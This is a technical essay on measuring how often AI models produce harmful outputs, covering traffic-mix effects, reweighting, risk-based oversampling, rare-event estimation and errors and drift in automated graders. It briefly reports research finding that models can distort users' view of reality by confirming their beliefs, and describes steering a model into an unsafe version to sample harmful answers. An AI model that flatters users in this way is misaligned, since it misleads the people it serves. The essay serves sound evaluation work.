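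Among 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, the most common severe form of disempowerment potential, a serious distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076%. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use. If ten percentage points of traffic moved from software to relationships and lifestyle, the overall rate of moderate or severe cases would rise by at least 0.7 points with no change in the model.

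Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. They used the same grading system for every month, so a change of grader didn't cause the rise. The timing alone doesn't show that the new models caused it.

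Sharma and colleagues first checked the mix of topics and found that the six riskiest had become more common, which is a mix effect. The rates within those topics also rose, so the mix of topics can't explain the whole trend. Kitagawa would call the remainder a behaviour effect, but that label could easily mislead here, because the people asking about relationships in late 2025 may have differed from those who asked a year earlier, or may have been more willing to say they were in distress. Signs of vulnerability among users increased substantially over the period. The trend was also gradual, which is evidence against the new models being the only cause.

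The sample may have changed too, because it includes only conversations that users chose to rate. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, users send fewer complaints about them, so other conversations become a larger part of the feedback. Suppose that users rate 10,000 conversations in a month, of which 4,000 are complaints about basic errors and 200 have disempowerment potential, a rate of 2%. If a more capable model halves the complaints and everything else stays the same, 200 of 8,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential. The rate rises by a quarter, to 2.5%, only because the model makes fewer basic errors. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to any one cause, and there isn't enough evidence to do so.

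The model may also change what users ask. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who like such conversations may return for more, and a model that handles personal questions well may attract more of those questions. A stricter model could lead some users to rephrase their requests and others to leave.

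The change in the rate over all traffic therefore has two parts:

(new model, new traffic) − (earlier model, old traffic)
= [(new model, old traffic) − (earlier model, old traffic)]
+ [(new model, new traffic) − (new model, old traffic)]

The upper bracket is the model's direct effect, which is the change in the rate when users ask the same things as before. The lower bracket is the effect of the change in what they ask. In the earlier example, 2% of prompts were high-risk and the total rate was 0.0796%. If a new model halves the rate on both kinds of prompt, to 1.5% and 0.01%, its direct effect is to lower the total to 0.0398%. But if users also come to trust the model with more sensitive questions and the high-risk share grows to 5%, the total becomes 0.0845%, which is higher than before even though the rate on each kind of prompt has halved.

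Developers can estimate the direct effect by having the new model answer stored requests. To find out how much of the change in requests the model itself caused, they need to give a random group of users the new model and everyone else the earlier one for several weeks. Outside trends affect both groups alike, so they cancel out. Users can't yet have reacted to the new model when they send their first message after the switch, so any difference between the groups in harmful answers to those messages is a direct effect. Later differences also include the effect of users' reactions.

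Those reactions can begin within a single conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that in most of the conversations with potential to distort a user's view of reality, the problem grew as the user looked for confirmation, the model gave it, and the user built on the answer. A test that adds a new model's reply to the end of a stored conversation leaves the user's earlier messages unchanged, so it can't show whether the new model would have steered the conversation differently earlier on.

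## Correcting for a changed mix of prompts

A bridge run is the best remedy for a changed mix, because both models answer the same prompts. It isn't always possible, since the developer may have withdrawn the earlier model or an outside reader may have only the published figures. An evaluator may also want to know the rate over real traffic, which can differ greatly from any test set. In these cases the evaluator can reweight the results, so that some prompts count for more and others for less. Each correction below needs more data than the one before it.

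### One set of shares for both models

Direct standardisation needs only each model's harmful-output rate in each category. The evaluator chooses one set of category shares, multiplies each model's category rates by those shares, and adds the results. In this invented example, the new test has twice as many self-harm prompts as the old one.

| | Share in old test | Share in new test | Standard share | Earlier model | New model |
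|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 20% | 40% | 30% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Fraud | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Other | 50% | 30% | 40% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Raw rate | | | | 0.80% | 0.93% |
| Standardised rate | | | | 0.98% | 0.80% |

The raw rate rises by 0.13 points and the standardised rate falls by 0.18. With 40,000 prompts per model, both changes would be statistically significant, though the rise only barely. The standard shares here are the average of the two mixes, so the fall equals the behaviour effect in Kitagawa's formula. Other shares are equally valid if they are the same for both models, but the evaluator should choose them before seeing the rates.

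The method assumes that the prompts in a category are equally risky in both tests, and that both tests contain every category. If the new test adds a category, the earlier model has no rate for it, so the evaluator has to leave it out for both models. That may remove the most important result. For instance, leaving out the category on controlled substances would hide the main difference between Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6.

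The first assumption fails when prompts within a category get harder. Suppose a quarter of the old self-harm prompts disguised their purpose, and half of the new ones do. The earlier model failed on 1% of the blunt prompts and 5% of the disguised ones, which gives the 2.0% in the table. The new model halves both rates, to 0.5% and 2.5%, but its category rate is 1.5% because more of its test prompts were disguised. On the old mix of blunt and disguised prompts, its category rate would have been 1.0%, and the standardised rate would have fallen by 0.33 points. The correction understates the improvement by nearly half, and a reader could not detect the error from the table.

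Splitting the self-harm category into blunt and disguised prompts would fix this example, but it would make the standardised rate less precise because each category would have fewer prompts. If a category has a standard share of 20% and only 50 prompts, one more or one fewer harmful output changes the standardised rate by 0.4 percentage points.

### Known shares of traffic

Post-stratification uses the same arithmetic, but the shares come from the target population. A developer might classify a large sample of a month's messages by topic, then use the topic shares to weight each topic's harmful-output rate in a smaller, graded sample. The weighted average estimates the rate over that month's traffic.

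Suppose that 1% of traffic concerns self-harm, 2% fraud and 97% everything else. At the rates in the table, the earlier model would give harmful outputs for 0.234% of traffic and the new model for 0.227%. The improvement almost disappears because "other" prompts now lead to more than four fifths of the harmful outputs, and the models do equally well on them.

But that result assumes that "other" prompts produce harmful outputs as often in real traffic as in the test set, which is unlikely. In a test set they are usually attempts to get forbidden content, whereas most "other" messages in real traffic are harmless. If the true rate on those messages is 0.001% for both models rather than 0.2%, the rates over traffic are 0.041% and 0.034%, a fall of 17%. Post-stratification works when the graded prompts are a sample of the traffic, or at least resemble it within each category, so it can't estimate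 rates in ordinary use from an adversarial test set.

Post-stratification also adds little precision when harms are rare. A random sample of traffic will contain slightly too many or too few high-risk prompts by chance, and post-stratification corrects that imbalance. In the earlier example, where 2% of prompts produced 75% of the failures, the correction would cut the variance of the estimated rate by only about 2%. Most of the uncertainty comes from how many of the high-risk prompts draw a harmful answer, and post-stratification does not reduce it.

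### Weights from a classifier that tells the samples apart

If the evaluator has the text of the old and new prompts, a classifier can take the place of the categories. The evaluator trains it to guess whether a prompt came from the old sample or the new one. Let c(x) be its estimated probability that prompt x is new. The weight for an old prompt is

w(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] × (number of old prompts / number of new prompts)

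A classifier trained to distinguish new prompts from old ones can estimate the density ratio, which is how common a given kind of prompt is in the new sample relative to the old one. If the samples are the same size, an old prompt to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of being new receives a weight of 4, and one assigned a 20% probability receives 0.25. The weighted share of the earlier model's answers that are harmful then estimates that model's harmful-answer rate on the new prompts.

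This method works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. The evaluator should weight each prompt with a classifier trained on other prompts, since a classifier can memorise its training examples. The evaluator must also assume that old and new prompts with the same weight are equally likely to produce a harmful output. If the prompts also differ in how well they disguise a harmful request, a classifier that uses only topic and length will leave that difference in difficulty uncorrected, as standardisation does.

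Uneven weights also cost precision. Kish's effective sample size gives a rough measure of the loss:

(Σw)² / Σw²

If 1,000 of 10,000 old prompts are of a kind that makes up 55% of the new sample, matching the new mix gives each of those prompts a weight of 5.5 and each of the other 9,000 a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 32,500, so the effective sample size is 10,000²/32,500, or about 3,080, which is less than a third of the actual number.

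The formula assumes that risk is unrelated to the weights, which is seldom true of rare harms. If the earlier model fails on 1% of the heavily weighted prompts and 0.1% of the rest, its raw rate is 0.19% and its weighted rate is about 0.60%. The weighted rate depends almost entirely on about ten failures that each count 5.5 times. Its standard error is 0.17 points, about the same as with 1,950 independent prompts. If the new model had a rate of 0.40% on 10,000 new prompts, the raw rate would appear to have doubled. After weighting, the rate would appear to have fallen by 0.20 points, or about a third, but with a margin of error of ±0.36 points.

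Reweighting can't correct for a kind of prompt that the old sample lacks, because there are no examples of it to weight. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give an idea of how much this can matter in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often recent OpenAI models misbehave in real use. The predictions were within a factor of about three on average. For six kinds of failure linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Sheahan and Carroll didn't apply density-ratio weights, but these would hardly have helped with those six, since WildChat contains very little agentic work.

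A classifier can also indicate a lack of overlap because of differences that don't matter. If every new prompt happens to end with a line break and no old one does, the classifier can separate the samples perfectly. The weights then shrink towards zero or become extremely large, even if the requests are the same. Evaluators therefore need to remove such irrelevant differences first, then check that the weighted old sample matches the new one in topic, language and length.

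### Choosing more of the prompts likely to fail

An evaluator can also plan to use weights from the start. When choosing which messages to label, the evaluator can select risky-looking ones at a higher rate than others, then weight each selected message by the inverse of its chance of selection. Labeling more risky messages turns up more harmful outputs, and the weights keep those extra messages from inflating the estimated rate.

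Suppose that 0.05% of the responses in a month's traffic are harmful. A classifier that takes little compute flags 1% of the responses, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. The harmful-output rate is therefore 4% among flagged responses and about 0.01% among the rest. In ten million responses, 100,000 are flagged. If the evaluator can label 20,000 responses and randomly selects 2,000 from the flagged group and 18,000 from the rest, each flagged response has a 1 in 50 chance of selection and each unflagged one has a 1 in 550 chance.

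The evaluator can expect about 80 harmful outputs among the flagged items and 2 among the rest. Dividing 82 by 20,000 would give 0.41%, about eight times the true rate. With the weights, each flagged harmful output stands for 50 responses and each unflagged one for 550, for a total of about 5,000 harmful outputs in ten million responses, or 0.05%.

The table shows the standard error for different ways of dividing the 20,000 labels.

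| Labels for flagged items | Labels for the rest | Harmful outputs expected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (their share of traffic) | 19,800 | 8 and 2.0 | 0.0156 points |
| 2,000 | 18,000 | 80 and 1.8 | 0.0086 points |
| 3,300 | 16,700 | 132 and 1.7 | 0.0084 points |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 400 and 1.0 | 0.0101 points |

Labeling 2,000 flagged items instead of 200 cuts the standard error almost in half. A purely random sample would need about 67,000 labels to reach the same standard error. Beyond roughly 3,300, more labels for flagged items make the estimate worse. With 2,000 labels on flagged items, the unflagged items contribute about three quarters of the variance, though they contain only a fifth of the harmful outputs. If the 1% of items flagged by the classifier contained 95% of the harmful outputs, the standard error would fall to 0.006 points.

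The extra precision from oversampling can determine whether a comparison detects a change. Suppose a second sample of the same design gives an estimated rate of 0.025% for a new model, a fall of 0.025 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on that fall is about ±0.021 points with oversampling, which is narrow enough to rule out no change. With random samples of the same size, the margin would be about ±0.038 points, which is too wide to do so.

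These margins rely on the normal approximation, which is unreliable when the estimate depends so heavily on an expected two harmful outputs among the 18,000 unflagged items. About one sample in six will contain no harmful outputs among those items. The estimate is then about 0.04%, and the usual formula gives a margin of only ±0.009 points, so the interval misses the true rate. An evaluator who finds none should add an upper limit for the unflagged part, using the rule of three or a Clopper-Pearson interval.

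Kish's effective sample size is misleading here in the opposite direction. Under the 2,000-label plan, it falls from 20,000 to about 18,300, which suggests a small loss of precision, but the variance falls by a factor of 3.4. The formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for the harm being concentrated among the items with small weights.

Every item must keep some chance of selection, because a classifier can be confidently wrong. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) describes two precautions in THREADSAFE, a procedure that buys reliable labels for online comments in order to audit a language model's labels. THREADSAFE guides its sampling with a statistical model that predicts each comment's reliable label. It moves each prediction towards one half in proportion to the model's uncertainty, so that a confident error by a model fitted on only a few hundred labels can't reduce a comment's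 chance of selection to almost zero. THREADSAFE also draws a fixed share of each batch uniformly at random. If that share is δ, the variance can't be much more than 1/δ times what uniform sampling would give. With a share of 20%, even a useless classifier can therefore increase the variance only about fivefold, and the estimate stays unbiased.

A classifier that looks only at the prompts is useful for comparing models, because both models can then answer the same selected prompts, weighted the same way, which allows a paired analysis. This also avoids the bias of keeping the prompts on which an earlier model failed, because prompts the earlier model handled well stay in the sample and get more weight.

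### Pinterest's daily estimate

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has run every day for over a year. The system measures posted content rather than a model's answers, but the statistical problem is the same. It estimates prevalence, the share of all views on a given day that went to content violating a given policy, so each violating post counts once per view.

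Each post, or pin, gets a sampling weight of

(views)^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest already uses to enforce its policies, and ε is a small positive number. Setting both exponents to 0 samples pins nearly uniformly, while ν = 1 and γ = 0 samples them in proportion to views. With both set to 1, a pin with a score of 0.5 is 50 times as likely to be sampled as an equally popular pin with a score of 0.01. New pins may have no score yet, so the system fills in a value such as the day's median so that they can still be sampled.

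Pinterest has billions of views a day spread over tens of millions of pins, so the system samples pins in a single pass through the logs. For each pin, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1, divides −ln U by the pin's weight, and keeps the pins with the smallest results. Pins with larger weights tend to get smaller results, so they are more likely to be kept.

If pᵢ is the chance of drawing pin i, Cᵢ its number of views, and Yᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is

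Σ(CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/pᵢ)

where both sums run over the sampled pins. When ν is 1, the views cancel out of Cᵢ/pᵢ, and a sampled pin counts in inverse proportion to its risk score. A violating pin with a score of 0.01 then counts as much as 50 with a score of 0.5. Dobi and colleagues warn that a few such heavily weighted pins can dominate a day's estimate, so Pinterest keeps every sampled pin on record for people to check.

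Pinterest labels the sample with a language model that can read both images and text. The model receives a version of the policy reviewed by Pinterest's subject experts and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence rating. Before Pinterest launches a metric, the model must reach a minimum quality on examples labeled by the experts. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically retests the model on refreshed examples. The model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of the human reviewers' accuracy, in relative terms, at less than a tenth of the cost.

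When Pinterest updates the model that produces its risk scores, it also runs the estimate with both the old and the new scores to check that the results agree within sampling error. They should agree, because the scores affect only which pins enter the sample. Worse scores widen the confidence interval but don't shift the estimate. A chat developer that replaced its classifier between two evaluations could run the same test.

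Using risk scores as well as views to choose the sample, rather than views alone, raised the share of violating pins in it by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Precision probably improved less. In the worked example above, oversampling found eight times as many harmful outputs but cut the variance by a factor of only 3.4. Dobi and colleagues keep the actual prevalence figures confidential and don't report how much narrower the intervals became in production. In a simulation with 0.5% violations, the intervals were clearly narrower.

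They report the smallest week-to-week change that Pinterest can detect with 80% power. It is 6.0% of the average prevalence with 50,000 labels a day, 6.5% with 100,000 and 5.0% with 10,000. A chat developer is unlikely to do as well on rare harms. At a rate of 0.05%, even with a tenfold lift, 10,000 labels a day would include only 50 harmful outputs, or 350 a week. The smallest detectable change between two weeks would then be about 21% at best.

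Pinterest's weights correct only for how pins were sampled. If people view riskier topics one week, prevalence rightly rises, because more of what they saw violated the policy. Dobi and colleagues find that in many policy areas, shifts in topic and the labeler's handling of unclear cases explain more of the daily variation than sampling error does. Labeling more pins doesn't reduce either source of variation. Because Pinterest stores each sampled pin's views by country, age of content and part of the site, one sample can be used to estimate the rate for each segment. Standardising those rates could then separate a change in what people view from a change in the rates within segments.

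### OpenAI's LASER

OpenAI has a method for choosing conversations to evaluate, called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). It combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find "high-value data" for safety evaluations. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and a logistic classifier can turn those numbers into a probability with very little computation. The word "recursively" suggests that the reasoning models' judgments help train the classifiers for the next round.

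A search of this kind can find many failures quickly. To produce a rate, it must also give every conversation a known, nonzero chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes how the company uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its slower Safety Reasoner model assesses. This is a sensible way to moderate a platform, but if content below some score never reaches the slower model, that content has no chance of selection, and weighting the slower model's verdicts can't reveal how much harm the small classifiers miss.

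### Harms too rare to sample

Importance sampling takes the same idea further. The evaluator draws samples from a distribution in which the harm is common and weights each sample by its probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the artificial one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied this to inputs, searching for those that lead to a given rare output. They used small models and formally specified input distributions. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that such searches often find no triggering input when the output's probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, so the estimate is zero. The method also needs the exact probability of each input, which nobody knows for the messages people type.

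*Estimating Tail Risks* avoids this difficulty by holding the prompt fixed and sampling outputs, whose probabilities can be computed from the language model. Angell and colleagues first make an unsafe version of the model. They calculate the average difference between the model's internal activity on unsafe and safe examples, then add a multiple of it to the model's activity as it writes, which makes harmful outputs more likely. They weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

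As a simplified example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so once in five. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. If each has a weight of 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.0001, which is the original model's rate. Ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful answer in 500 tries. On the benchmarks that Angell and colleagues used, their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to match its results.

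A form of the overlap condition applies here too. The unsafe version must be able to produce every answer that the original can, or some harmful answers will never appear in the sample. Angell and colleagues guarantee this by blending some of the original model's word probabilities into the unsafe version's, or by switching to the original model after the first few words. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial models.

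Each estimate gives the chance of harm for one prompt, and the weights correct only for sampling from an altered model. The overall rate would depend on the mix of prompts even if every estimate were exact, so to compare two models, the evaluator would still need to calculate both rates using the same prompt shares.

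## Errors and changes in the grader

Even when two models answer the same prompts, their measured rates of harmful output can be misleading, because every grader, whether a person or a program, mislabels some responses. A response is truly harmful if an expert applying the written policy would judge it harmful. A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful. Its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless, and its false-positive rate is one minus specificity.

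### Why false positives dominate when harm is rare

If R is the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

measured rate = Se × R + (1 − Sp) × (1 − R)

The first term is the harm that the grader catches, and the second is the harmless responses that it flags by mistake.

Suppose the true rate of harmful responses is 0.05%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.10%. Among a million responses, 500 are harmful and the grader catches 450 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,500 harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate. About 31% of the flagged responses are harmful. This share is called the positive predictive value, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for it.

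If the developer then improves the grader so that its false-positive rate is 0.05%, it still catches 450 harmful responses but wrongly flags only about 500. The measured rate drops to 0.095%, a fall of about a third, even though the model hasn't changed. The grader's specificity has risen from 99.90% to 99.95%, which few readers would notice in a list of technical changes.

False positives also make real improvements look smaller. If the developer keeps the first grader and halves the true rate to 0.025%, the measured rate falls only from 0.145% to 0.122%, a drop of 16% instead of 50%. The difference in percentage points is nearly right because the false positives cancel in the subtraction, but they don't cancel in the ratio. They also add noise. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting this halving takes about 94,000 prompts per model with a perfect grader and about 415,000 with the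 imperfect one.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates rates below a certain point and understates rates above it. For the grader in the example, that point is about 1%, so that grader would overstate most of the rates developers now publish.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests. Solving the equation above for R gives

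R = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, it turns both 0.145% and 0.095% back into 0.05%, and the false improvement disappears. But the evaluator has to know the specificity very accurately. If people check s harmful and r harmless responses to estimate the two properties, and the grader labels n responses in all, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

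[m(1 − m)/n + R² × Se(1 − Se)/s + (1 − R)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where m is the measured rate. Uncertainty about sensitivity is multiplied by R², which is tiny when harm is rare. Uncertainty about specificity is multiplied by (1 − R)², which is almost 1.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example in which a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which was estimated from 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. Without that false positive, the corrected figure would have been about 5.7%.

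Harmful-output rates are a hundred times lower, so the problem is worse. If people check 1,000 harmless responses and find that the grader wrongly flagged one, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. With a measured rate of 0.145%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.16%. To get the margin down to ±0.025 percentage points, half the true rate of 0.05%, people would have to check about 76,000 harmless responses, even if everything else were known exactly. Checking a random 76,000 responses and counting the harmful ones, without using the grader, would be more precise, with a margin of about ±0.016 points.

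When the estimated false-positive rate is higher than the measured rate, the corrected rate is negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether recommendation models name titles that exist in a catalog. On one dataset, it had only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, a common practice that can hide how noisy an estimate is. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, make the more basic objection that the correction is often used as if the test's accuracy were known with certainty.

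Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for uncertainty about the grader. They also suggest a small pilot, of perhaps ten responses of each type, to decide how to divide the remaining human checks between correct and incorrect answers. A pilot of that size suits the moderate error rates in their examples, but when harm is rare, ten harmless responses are too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.10% from one of 0.05%.

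### When the grader errs more often on one model

So far the grader has made the same errors on both models, but a new model might explain its refusals at length and repeat parts of the dangerous request. A grader that reacts to certain words would then flag more of these refusals. Suppose the new model halves the true rate to 0.025%, but its style raises the grader's false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.15%. The measured rate rises from 0.145% to 0.172%. If the evaluator corrects both results using the specificity measured on the earlier model, the new model's rate comes out at 0.081%. The corrected results show a rise of about 60% even though the true rate halved, which is a larger error than in the uncorrected comparison.

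Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of error in real data from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With the language model Mistral Large as the grader, the raw results put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. The grader was close to useless on Gemma's answers and moderately good on Qwen's. Correcting each model's results with its own error rates removed the false conclusion, but the interval became too wide to show which model was better.

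The results for a second subject, mathematics, are more worrying for evaluators who hope to spot the problem in advance. Fiedler found no significant difference in how well the grader handled the two models, and their true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction still gave a significant gap of 8.9 points in the wrong direction.

He had better results with PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. This method starts from the rate people find in a random sample of one model's responses. It then adjusts that rate according to how the grader's labels on the sample differ from its labels on the full set, giving the adjustment less weight when the grader is poor. The method needs human labels for each model, and it saves little work when harm is rare. With the grader in the example, unlimited machine labels would cut the variance of the human estimate by only about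 28%.

A grader's error doesn't always differ between models. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the grader came from the same company as one of the four models it graded, but its net error was almost the same on that model's answers as on the others'.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a grader need not be perfect to detect a change, because its biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. This is right for a difference in points, although the grader's errors shrink the measured difference somewhat. But freezing the grader doesn't guarantee that its biases stay the same, because it can still make different errors when the answers change. Kaplan's null test measures random noise but can't detect this problem, because it compares two samples from one model, which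 have the same style.

### A toxicity scorer that changed under its users

The best-documented case of grader drift is the Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. Researchers had used it to build RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 text openings for testing whether language models continue them in a toxic way. The published scores dated from before September 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of prompts above the toxicity threshold fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a fall of 49%, although those two counts imply 46%. About 10,000 prompts had dropped below the threshold, and only 232 had risen above it.

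The change also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored each model's output when the model was added, so its table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. The benchmark was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output of all 37 models. The share of toxic responses changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th to 23rd.

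Drift in the grader can also change which prompts fall into each group, if the grader is used to sort them. Many researchers report toxicity separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Some had rescored the models' responses but kept the 2020 labels for the prompts, so their "toxic" group contained thousands of prompts that the current scorer rated harmless. Models looked safer on that group than when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both prompts and responses.

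Perspective's owners sometimes updated it without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that people running a continuing benchmark keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the scores change, they should rescore the outputs of every earlier model. For rare harms, the control set has to be large. With 1,000 harmless responses, a drop in the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.05% would cut the expected number of false alarms from 1 to 0.5, too small a change to notice. With 100,000, it would cut the number from 100 to 50.

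### How much graders disagree

A grader also changes when the evaluator switches to another language model. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much the choice of model matters, using 141 items from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. Three language models judged every item under five wordings of the instructions and three temperature settings, eight times each, for 50,760 judgments. In the April 2026 version of the paper, disagreement between judges accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the instructions for about 4%. The judges agreed on most items, and nearly all their disagreement was over whether a refusal was adequate in a small group of borderline cases.

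The usual standard error omits this variance, and testing more items doesn't reduce it. In Messing's simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value 42% of the time with few items and only 7% with many, because adding items narrowed the intervals around the result of one particular setup. Kaplan summarises Messing's finding as standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

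That figure applies to a claim about how safe a model is under any reasonable judge. Comparing two models with the same judge requires less correction, because a judge that is strict with both shifts both rates. Kaplan found that most of the noise in his comparisons came from the tested model rather than the judge. The danger is a judge that is strict with one model and lenient with the other, which Messing acknowledges his method does not yet measure.

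Messing recommends averaging over several judges. This helps, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The design effect formula for clustered prompts gives the same result, 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21). In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

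Consistency does not prove that a judge is correct. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a language model judged the same episodes twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time, and passed 92% of the episodes the benchmark failed.

### Certifying a rate with an imperfect judge

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to show that a model's failure rate is below a fixed tolerance. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that combines a small set of human labels with a large set of machine labels. The human labels provide estimates of the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, which convert the tolerance α into the rate that the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit:

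α′ = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × α

The model passes only if its measured rate is below α′ by a margin that covers the uncertainty in both sets of labels. The margin is wide when there are few human labels, so an unsafe model should still pass no more than about 5% of the time.

The earlier model has a true rate of 0.05% and a measured rate of 0.145%. With a tolerance of 0.1%, α′ is 0.19%. If people have labeled a random 20,000 responses and the judge has labeled a million, the margin lowers the threshold to about 0.149%, so the model barely passes. The human labels alone would be stronger evidence. They should include about 10 harmful responses, while a model with a true rate of 0.1% would average 20 and have about a 1% chance of producing 10 or fewer.

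Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test is more powerful than one that uses only human labels. In this example, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.022%, less than half the true rate of harm. Their experiments cover much more common failures. In one simulation with a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels, a good judge helps a great deal. They caution that their normal approximations may be less precise for rare failures and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a possible remedy. They also find that prediction-powered methods usually detect a safe model more often than their test, but that their test provides more information about the judge.

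### Regrading old responses and auditing both models

A developer that has kept the old responses can easily correct for grader drift by having one frozen grader label the earlier model's stored responses and the new model's responses together, as OpenAI has done when regrading earlier results. The grader's version, its instructions, the policy text, the score that counts as harmful and any randomness in its answers must all stay fixed. A grader that another company hosts may change or disappear, so a model whose weights the evaluator holds is safer.

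Evaluators can replace a frozen grader when a better one becomes available or the policy changes, and regrade all the stored responses with the new one. In the opening example, regrading the earlier model's responses would change its rate from 0.145% to 0.095%, and the apparent improvement would disappear. For Claude Opus 4, regrading the May 2025 answers with the August grader would have shown how much of the unexplained 1.16-point rise came from grading. Evaluators should also choose the grader before they see how the models compare, preferably on separate data, as Feng and colleagues advise. Otherwise they may choose the grader that favours the new model.

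Regrading can't show whether the frozen grader is equally accurate on both models, so people need to check a sample of its labels for each one. Many evaluators check only the flagged responses, which removes false positives but doesn't show how many harmful responses the grader missed. If the grader flags 90% of harmful responses, a true rate of 0.05% gives a confirmed rate of 0.045%. If the new model words its harmful answers more subtly and the grader flags only 60% of them, the confirmed rate falls to 0.030% even though the true rate hasn't changed.

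The audit therefore needs random samples of both flagged and unflagged responses from each model. Here is an invented example with a million graded responses per model:

| | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the grader | 1,450 | 1,225 |
| Harmful among 400 flagged responses checked | 124 | 73 |
| Confirmed harmful-output rate | 0.045% | 0.022% |
| Harmful among 20,000 unflagged responses checked | 1 | 0 |
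| 95% upper limit for missed harm | 0.028% | 0.018% |

With 800 checks, the evaluator can show that confirmed harm fell by 0.023 percentage points, with a margin of about ±0.008. The 40,000 checks of unflagged responses give a much weaker result. If the grader missed almost nothing from the earlier model and 0.018% from the new one, most of the fall would disappear once the missed harm was counted. A second, different grader can make the checks of unflagged responses more efficient by picking out suspicious ones for people to check more often, with the usual weights to correct for the oversampling.

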